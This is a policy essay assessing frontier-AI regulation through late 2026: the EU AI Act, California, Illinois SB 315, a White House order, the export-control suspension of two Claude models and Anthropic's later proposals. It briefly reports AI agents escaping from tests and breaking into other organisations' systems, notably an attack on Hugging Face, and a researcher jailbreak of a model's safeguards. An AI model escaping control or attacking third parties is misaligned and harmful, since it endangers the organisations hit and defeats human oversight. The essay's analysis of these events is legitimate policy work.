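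Several arguments support the Commission. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is operating in the real world, even if its developer never meant to test it there. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has argued that the Act can cover an AI system once the developer deploys it internally, or once staff in the EU use its output. Developers can also hardly be expected to manage a model's risks from the start of training if the Act covers nothing they do before release.

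An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch think Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for the reporting duty, and that a report would then have to cover the internal model too.

The Commission's case looks reasonable for a model that a company plans to release to customers. It is much weaker for a model built only for internal use. Such models could be among the most dangerous, since a developer might use them for years to do its research. SB 53 is the weaker law, but its rule on this point is clearer, since it at least requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from internal use.

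### How the EU measures up

The answers to the questions drawn from Anthropic's three elements changed between April and December 2026, because the Commission gained its powers in between.

| Question | On 30 April 2026 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies publish a safety policy? | Partly: signatories must give the AI Office a full framework, but publish a summary only where necessary | The same |
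| Must they publish test results? | Partly, on the same terms | The same |
| Can anyone check what they publish? | Signatories normally need outside evaluators, but the AI Office could not demand access | Yes, the AI Office can demand documents and examine models |
| Does a weak policy cost the company anything? | It could break the law, but without a fine | Yes, up to 3 per cent of turnover |
| Does the law stick to catastrophic risks from frontier models? | No, though the upper tier of the model chapter mostly does | The same |
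| How far had the law got? | In force | In force and enforceable for models released since August 2025 |

This is nearly the reverse of California's result. The EU has real incentives and an inspector, but tells the public less than Anthropic wanted.

### Was the AI Act "surgical"?

Taken as a whole, the EU's AI Act is clearly not the narrowly targeted regulation Anthropic called for. It has 113 articles and covers many subjects, including exam marking, border control, credit scores and AI in lifts. It also regulates deepfakes and child safety, which Anthropic's proposal left out. It is hard to imagine Anthropic describing a similar bill in the US Congress in 2024 as narrowly targeted.

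The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has six articles, and its upper tier applies to a small number of companies. Those companies must identify dangerous capabilities, match safeguards to them and show what they have done, which is very much what Anthropic asked for. Anthropic could fairly object to the copyright policy and the summary of training data, and perhaps to the threshold of 10^25 operations, which will cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But a developer that already had a good scaling policy would not have had to start again.

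Anthropic gave a political reason for keeping the subjects apart in its statement, warning that one of the worst outcomes for catastrophe prevention would be for people to associate the necessary rules with burdensome or illogical ones. The Omnibus was a fair test of this, since European businesses had complained loudly about the Act and lawmakers were looking for things to cut. They postponed the high-risk rules but left the frontier rules alone, which suggests the worry was exaggerated, at least in Brussels.

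The breadth of the Act caused a different problem, which Anthropic had not predicted. The frontier rules inherited ideas from product law that don't fit them. Product rules begin at "placing on the market", which makes sense for a toaster because it can't hurt anyone outside the factory until it is sold. But an AI model can attack another company while its developer is still testing it. The definition of a serious incident has the same flaw. A separate law on frontier models might have avoided both flaws, though the EU might never have passed one.

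### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, eight weeks after Anthropic's statement, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it is broad. It promotes the AI industry, requires labels on AI-generated content and regulates "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions.

One article of the law requires developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The government's decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The law doesn't require developers to publish any of this.

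South Korea met the deadline with a law in force, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Even after that, a frontier developer will have more reason to fear bad publicity, or a ministry order to stop, than the fine.

**Britain** had no such law at the deadline. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the new Labour government said it would seek to pass legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make companies' voluntary commitments binding. The government had not published the bill by 30 April 2026.

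No British law required anyone to test frontier models, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had produced some of the best public evidence of their risks. The institute relied on developers to give it access to their models. If a developer had stopped cooperating, the institute could have done little more than study the products already on sale. Britain's record suggests that a lack of evidence was not always what kept governments from regulating.

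**China** is the hardest to place on Anthropic's scale. Since August 2023, its generative AI rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. These requirements restrict release more than anything in SB 53 or the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. But they mainly aim to control content, so a company could pass by limiting what its chatbot says about politics, without anyone testing whether it helps with pathogens.

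In September 2025 a Chinese national standards body also addressed catastrophic risks in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses the misuse of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI. The framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without penalty. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but sets no capability thresholds.

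China still had no general AI law at the deadline. The State Council, the central government, had listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then switched to vaguer language about advancing work on AI legislation. Because Beijing can impose requirements on a company without a statute, the lack of one matters less than it would in Washington, but it is also difficult for outsiders to know what Chinese developers have to do.

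## Rules made after the deadline, and whether delay made them worse

Anthropic warned in 2024 that governments would end up with "knee-jerk regulation" if they waited. The United States is the best test of this because its federal government had no frontier AI law at the deadline and was discussing mandatory safety reviews within a week. The EU's enforcement powers, by contrast, began in August 2026 on a date it had set two years earlier.

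By early December 2026 the federal government had issued an executive order that companies did not have to follow, and forced Anthropic to switch off two models for nearly three weeks. Congress had discussed several bills but passed none. Illinois enacted the main new American statute on frontier safety.

### The White House turns to pre-release review

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities changed White House discussions of AI regulation. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would put frontier models through a safety review before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs, according to The Framework Newsletter (2026). Less than seven weeks earlier, the White House had asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

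Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the former White House AI czar, David Sacks, wanted little or no regulation and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on models like Mythos. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favoured a voluntary preview for the government. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Trump was due to sign a broad order on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reported that officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

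The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. News reports tended to describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, which would normally come after the release to trusted partners.

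The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. The clearinghouse may turn out to be the most useful part of the order, because models were finding serious flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them.

Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered the order more significant, describing it as voluntary in form but the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. That description overlooks CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had already examined unreleased models, although CAISI had only about 30 staff and the NSA's role was new.

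The order was certainly hurried, with its central provision still changing in the last two weeks. But it put no burden on anybody, so it didn't go wrong in the way Anthropic had predicted. Its main weakness is that it covers only hacking, the danger that had just made headlines. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for the new process, although CAISI could still test it under its older agreements. Anthropic had given biological and other mass-casualty weapons as much weight as cyberattacks.

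### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department requiring it to cut off both models for foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone and announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

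#### The legal basis

The government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis, as the legal website Just Security noted. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed others to examine the legal argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which the government uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence to export something. The Commerce Department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. These letters take effect at once, with no public consultation.

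The department cited two provisions. One covers exports for military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, which is a strange basis for an order that applied equally to Canadian students. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither settles whether letting a foreigner use a chatbot counts as an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had written in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself had complained about. But the export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States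 as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible, at least for the weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers. He was much less sure that it covered all remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not adequately cover such access.

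#### The disputed jailbreak

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a few simple vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's tests, three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the suspension withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its flagship product back.

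Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### How it ended

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was back on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

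The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the court may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

Of everything that happened after the deadline, this export-control order came closest to "knee-jerk regulation". Officials acted three days after a release, under a law written for other purposes, against one company and without a published standard. Tech Policy Press called export controls a blunt tool for the job, and that seems right, since an order about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the product.

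It is not clear that the delay in passing a law led to the use of export controls against Fable 5. Anthropic complained that the government should block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but its own 2024 proposal included no power to block a model. If Congress had enacted that proposal, an official worried about Fable 5 would still have had to use export controls. A law with a way to verify safety claims might have helped Anthropic and the government agree on the facts, which would have been very useful that weekend.

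Politics may also have mattered more than timing. The Pentagon had already broken with Anthropic, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models of comparable ability. However, DW reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode made the June order's "voluntary" procedure harder to refuse. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow it. When the administration finalised its framework in early August, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, developers had good reason to take part whether or not they wanted to. Companies also can't plan for a rule they learn about on a Friday evening. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected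 that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois took more care with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been "unwilling", Capitol News Illinois reported.

The bill looks rushed from its legislative record. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement was introduced* shows that it began in January 2025 as technical changes to a law on predatory lending. Senators replaced the entire text in May 2026 and passed the new version on 21 May, and the House had approved it by 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert.

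Legislators wrote the final text of the Illinois law quickly, but they mostly assembled it from provisions that other people had argued about for a year and a half. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill from February 2025, proposed yearly outside audits. A second bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), proposed published safety frameworks and incident reports in February 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the final version also took most of its definitions and duties from California and New York.

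The audit is the main addition, and Latham & Watkins found nothing like it in the California or New York laws. Under the enacted Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it works like this:

1. Every year, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
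2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

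This partly provides the verification Anthropic asked for in 2024. The auditor checks whether a company has written a framework and followed it, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company with a weak one could pass every year. The act also doesn't require the auditor to test any models.

The rest is close to California's law, with a few changes. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns and send the whistleblower a monthly update on any investigation. The state can charge large developers for running the system.

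The act shows small signs of haste. It exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests but mistakenly cites a section that has nothing to do with whistleblowers. It also sets a daily fine for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but never defines the term. That statement must list the company's major owners, which has little to do with catastrophes. A legislature can easily fix such mistakes, and none looks likely to hold back progress.

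A more serious flaw was that Illinois copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Building on earlier work had kept Illinois from acting in a panic, but it also preserved this early mistake. Ten days after Pritzker signed the act, Hugging Face disclosed an attack that a California official later said fell outside that definition.

Transformer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the act, while a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The Illinois House voted for it unanimously.

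Connecticut's legislature also passed a broad AI act just after the deadline, on 1 May. It covers frontier models as well as chatbots, hiring and the labelling of AI content, and the governor said he would sign it. The act was hardly rushed either, since this was its sponsor's third attempt.

### Congress tries again

In late May, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was offering mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Transformer. He seemed to rule out mandatory safety standards. A draft called the Great American AI Act appeared on 4 June, and a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. The main issues in these House proposals were audits, incident reports and preemption.

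Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argued that opponents of regulation had miscalculated by blocking a federal law, because the states had used the time to pass stricter ones. After the Illinois act, safety campaigners who might once have given up state laws in exchange for a federal copy of SB 53 would expect audits as well. The act lets a company comply by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could still override the act, but it would now be visibly removing requirements already in law.

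The Senate's proposal went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report from September on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

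The proposal was much closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to any frontier AI law enacted by then. A year earlier, Cruz had been trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. The right to go to court would have made the blocking power far less arbitrary than a letter from the Commerce Department. Much would have depended on the details, but the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

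| Measure | Hasty or built on earlier work? | Scope | Rules or discretion? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Hurried, but extended existing voluntary testing | Narrow: cyber capabilities | The NSA director decides which models count | In effect, but companies can decline to take part |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hasty | Two models, but every user | Discretion, on a doubtful legal basis | Ended on 30 June |
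| Illinois SB 315 | Quickly assembled from earlier bills and laws | Narrow: catastrophic risks | Rules; the Attorney General must go to court for the main penalties | Enacted; in force from January 2027 |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation for months | Most advanced models | Power to block, with a right to go to court | Not enacted |

### What the summer's accidents led to

Anthropic's worry about knee-jerk laws applies most after an accident, and there were several in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. No American legislature passed a panicked law in response. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under existing laws, and the state's governor ordered new safety plans. European officials sent companies requests for information. The Senate talks were under way at the time, but Cruz described their subject as biological and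 nuclear threats, so there is little reason to attribute the draft to the accidents.

This is only moderate evidence against Anthropic's prediction, because nobody died in these incidents and most voters probably never heard of Hugging Face. A power cut that killed people would put more pressure on legislators to act hastily. Legislatures are also slow, which keeps some of their bad ideas from becoming law, and the one really abrupt decision came from an official who could act alone.

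### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In his June 2026 personal essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei made an argument that seems to undercut the 2024 statement. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, laws written ahead of time had run a high risk of being "ineffective", because it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law might have demanded a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the real problem. He mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control.

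His example was Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote that if a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, very likely 95% of the work will go to requirements that hardly matter, and some of the biggest risks won't be on the list. A company can then rewrite its policy, but rewriting a law is much harder for a legislature.

This partly fits the 2024 appeal. Amodei still supported an early transparency law as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules, and transparency was the first thing Anthropic asked for in 2024. On this reading, the company wanted a limited law soon and a stricter one once the dangers were clear, which is sensible and consistent.

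Among other things, Anthropic's 2024 statement asked for incentives, possibly including official standards for companies' policies, and an early law could most easily have gone wrong there. The statement also presented the company's scaling policy as a prototype for legislation, but by 2026 Amodei was using the same policy to show why rigid rules written in advance fail. He may have learned from experience, but governments that hesitated in 2024 could fairly say that his later argument supports them.

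Other early laws give him some support. California's definition of an incident is one example, and Colorado's general law on AI discrimination is a clearer one. Companies spent 2025 preparing for the Colorado law. In May 2026 both chambers voted to replace it with lighter disclosure rules, according to The Framework Newsletter. The original law did not address catastrophic risk, but it shows how much effort a premature rule can waste.

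Still, California's mistake did little harm because SB 53 required little, and Illinois could build on its text. This is the best argument for passing a modest law early. Illinois legislators could concentrate on audits because California had already defined "frontier developer" and decided what such a developer had to publish. Without SB 53, they would have had to write everything from scratch in 2026, with Mythos Preview in the news.

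Amodei's hope that transparency would supply the evidence for better laws has had less support so far. Minds in Washington changed because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. SB 53 was in force by then, but Anthropic would probably have announced it without the law, because the company needed to explain why the public couldn't have the model.

Asking governments to act in advance is also difficult because politicians seem to become persuadable only as the chance to prevent harm runs out. In 2024 Anthropic warned that the window for preventing the risks was closing. In 2026 Amodei wrote that clear evidence of danger, together with a public backlash, had opened a "window of opportunity" for policy. He admitted that it had been hard to convince most policymakers while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. A warning alone was enough for a light law in California, but it took a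 model that could break into software to get the White House talking about safety reviews.

Delay did harm, though mainly not the harm Anthropic predicted. Most of the rules made after April 2026 were no worse than the earlier ones, and the Illinois act, SB 315, was better on verification. But they came late and will take longer still to have any effect. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't have to follow a published framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. That is almost eighteen months after Pritzker signed it, about as long as Anthropic had given governments to act. Judging by 2026, several generations of models will come out before the first audit is due.

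## How the warning was received, and what Anthropic did next

Some critics of the October 2024 statement thought Anthropic wanted rules that would protect its own business. Others thought it supported regulation only half-heartedly, because it had done little for the California bill Governor Newsom had just vetoed. Both criticisms are easier to judge now that Anthropic has paid for political campaigns, rewritten its scaling policy and drafted its own federal bill.

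### Reactions in November 2024

Some news coverage made the warning sound more alarming than it was. ZDNET's headline was "Anthropic warns of AI catastrophe if governments don't regulate in 18 months". Anthropic had written that the chance to prevent risks in advance was running out, not that a catastrophe would follow once the eighteen months were up. If ZDNET's version had been accurate, Anthropic would have been proved wrong if no catastrophe had occurred by May 2026. The Digital Insider's *Anthropic urges AI regulation to avoid catastrophes* was closer to the original, and reported that the next eighteen months were critical for policymakers.

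The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had opposed SB 1047, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The term traditionally describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. In arguments about AI, people often mean that an established company is asking for rules it can afford and smaller rivals can't. JD Vance, the senator elected vice-president five days after the statement, had raised the same worry at a Senate hearing, where he said that laws passed under pressure from the leading AI companies might benefit those companies rather than consumers.

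Andreessen also thought there was little to regulate, because he saw AI as just mathematics. Amodei replied at a San Francisco conference on 20 November that a brain is "just math" too, and so is the whole universe (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*). That is a good reply to Andreessen's slogan, but it doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, since a company can warn of a real danger and still propose a rule that suits it. Amodei also told the conference that current models were "not smart enough" and "not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk, which makes it less likely that he was trying to frighten people into regulating.

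The complaint about half-heartedness came from people who wanted regulation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the statement was very good overall, but wrote that Anthropic's proposal "sounds like SB 1047", a bill Anthropic had supported only hesitantly. Anthropic wrote in the statement that it had been "positive about it overall", but that the bill was imperfect and had failed to win over "a critical mass of stakeholders". Mowshowitz found this a weak objection to a bill that both houses of the legislature had passed. Anthropic was also one of those stakeholders, and more influential than most.

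He complained that the company did not explain what SB 1047 should have done differently. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic had set out its objections at length in July, and the legislature had accepted several of them. But he also noticed that the statement's call for flexible regulation was inconsistent with Anthropic's position that summer, when it had resisted giving officials discretion, the obvious way to make a law flexible.

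Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, praised the statement's urgency and wished the company had supported SB 1047 more fully. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, preferred liability and insurance. These give a developer or its insurer a financial reason to find the right precautions, so nobody has to work them out in advance. They work less well for the largest disasters, where the damage could far exceed what the company can pay. Amodei had suggested both mechanisms in his August letter, so Filan's disagreement with Anthropic was smaller than it might seem.

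### Who noticed the deadline

Anthropic's eighteen-month warning got a little attention in 2024 and hardly any when the period ended. Anthropic published the statement in the last week of a presidential campaign, when most people interested in American policy were busy with the election. On one forum, a link post titled *Anthropic—The case for targeted regulation* drew no comments. Mowshowitz discussed the timing, but he focused on Anthropic's older forecast of risks within two to three years rather than on the eighteen months. He thought that forecast had left a very narrow window for acting in advance, given how slowly governments move, and that presumably only one to two years of it remained.

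Few people marked the end of the eighteen months. One who did was the editor of a newsletter from Electe, which sells data analysis to small businesses. The newsletter's first article had been about Anthropic's statement. In June 2026 the editor added a note to *Anthropic Urges Proactive AI Regulation as Technology Advances*, saying that the window "has now closed" and inviting readers to reread the article "with the scoreboard in hand".

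The note correctly says that there was no federal framework, but its other claims are weaker. It describes a "state-by-state patchwork" that Anthropic had supposedly warned about, but only two states had enacted frontier safety laws by the deadline, their laws were similar, and Anthropic had recommended state laws as a backstop. The note also says the EU had enforced its AI Act, when the Commission could not yet fine a model developer.

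Anthropic didn't draw attention to the date either. When it announced its new policy framework that June, it wrote that governance needed to "keep pace" with AI but did not mention that the eighteen months had just ended. By then, the company could make a much more persuasive argument by pointing to Claude Mythos Preview than by citing the date.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law that would require the largest developers, but not smaller ones, to publish their safety frameworks and test results.

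David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture that October. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the technology he was building. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

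Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, applied its main requirements only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to want them harmed.

I think that's mostly right about start-ups.

 

Sacks's version of the charge holds only if the rules burden small rivals more than Anthropic, and SB 53 does nearly the opposite. Established companies do get a small advantage, because they will already have compliance staff, while a start-up has to plan for crossing the revenue threshold. But the burden of being one of the few companies the law covers is much larger than that advantage.

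The charge is more plausible when it concerns foreign competitors and open-weight models. Anthropic has supported limits on exporting AI chips to China, and in 2026 it complained to the US government that Alibaba had copied Claude's abilities through distillation. Some AI researchers called this another form of regulatory capture, arguing that Anthropic really wanted Washington to ban Chinese open-weight models, which thousands of American businesses use and might replace with Claude. Anthropic has answered that none of the state bills it endorsed singles out open models. That is a fair point about the state bills, but the Alibaba complaint went to the federal government. Anthropic would clearly gain from such a ban. Outsiders can't tell whether that is why it complained, because a company whose product really had been copied would complain too.

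Anthropic also began to spend heavily on politics. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group's opponent, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised about $125 million. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's new proposals.

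The money is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is self-interested, because a company might spend it out of conviction or to buy influence. It is better evidence that Anthropic isn't half-hearted. Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration also count against the idea that it is cultivating a friendly regulator.

### The scaling policy without a promise to pause

In October 2024 Anthropic said it was "fundamentally convinced" that companies could comply with scaling policies "while remaining competitive in the marketplace". Sixteen months later it decided it could not promise to comply with the most expensive part of its own scaling policy.

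The 2024 policy committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model crossed a capability threshold before the required security was ready. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had overseen the earlier policy, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". TIME reported that the company would still consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

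Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests had turned out to be less conclusive than it had hoped, and often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, the main example, quick tests no longer ruled out the risk but didn't establish it either, and a proper laboratory study took so long that newer models appeared before it finished. Governments had been slow to act, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to provide the security needed at the highest levels without help from the state.

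The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a plan for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic has since explained why it thinks pausing alone would achieve little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would also need to be able to check that the others had stopped.

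This is a serious argument. If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, less careful companies might release the same dangerous models a few months later. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it even when that puts it at a disadvantage. The 2024 version already had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones. The new version made that exception the general approach.

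The revision partly undermines the claim that scaling policies are a workable prototype for law. Testing models, publishing the results and adding safeguards at ASL-3 have proved workable, since Anthropic has done all three and stayed in business. The promise to stop has not, and Anthropic's explanation is that one company can't keep such a promise alone. That is a good reason to have a law, because a law can bind every American developer at once. But the law would have to differ from the one the prototype suggests, because companies that write their own thresholds will be tempted to rewrite them just when they start to matter.

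Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 partly to stop companies from cutting back their safety programmes, but it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its own promise about eight weeks after the law took effect.

### The June 2026 framework

In January, three months before the deadline, Amodei was still asking for modest laws. He wrote in an essay, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation". By June he thought the time to start there had passed, because Mythos Preview had made the risks clear.

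Amodei now modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wrote that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if a model failed to meet high safety standards. Either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection could do the testing. He added that nuclear materials might become the right comparison instead of aircraft, perhaps soon, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

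Anthropic set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the 2024 warning had included. Developers would have to publish a report on these risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Anthropic wanted the public version of the report to be detailed enough for a reader to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. This standard is far more demanding than any in the California or New York laws.

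Anthropic also addressed a problem it had ignored in 2024, that companies will look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the good ones to companies at random.

The framework is less definite about the power to block a model. Although the announcement called for "authority with teeth", the framework would have allowed fairly weak authority. Anthropic offered "a range of options", from an agency that could ban releases itself to one that would have to sue. Under another option, the agency could act only on specific failures, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. Anthropic wrote that lawmakers might begin with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

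The framework also keeps a weakness of California's definition of a critical safety incident. It mostly uses that definition, except that the theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt. A month later OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and under Anthropic's definition, lawyers would have had much the same argument over whether OpenAI had to report it.

Even so, the framework seems unlikely to have been a bid for light regulation, because Anthropic was asking for an agency that could stop it from selling its main product at a time when no federal law required it even to publish a safety policy.

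### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026), but it was considerably weaker than the framework in several respects. The details of the draft in this table come from Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

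| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; government standards, and perhaps licences | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
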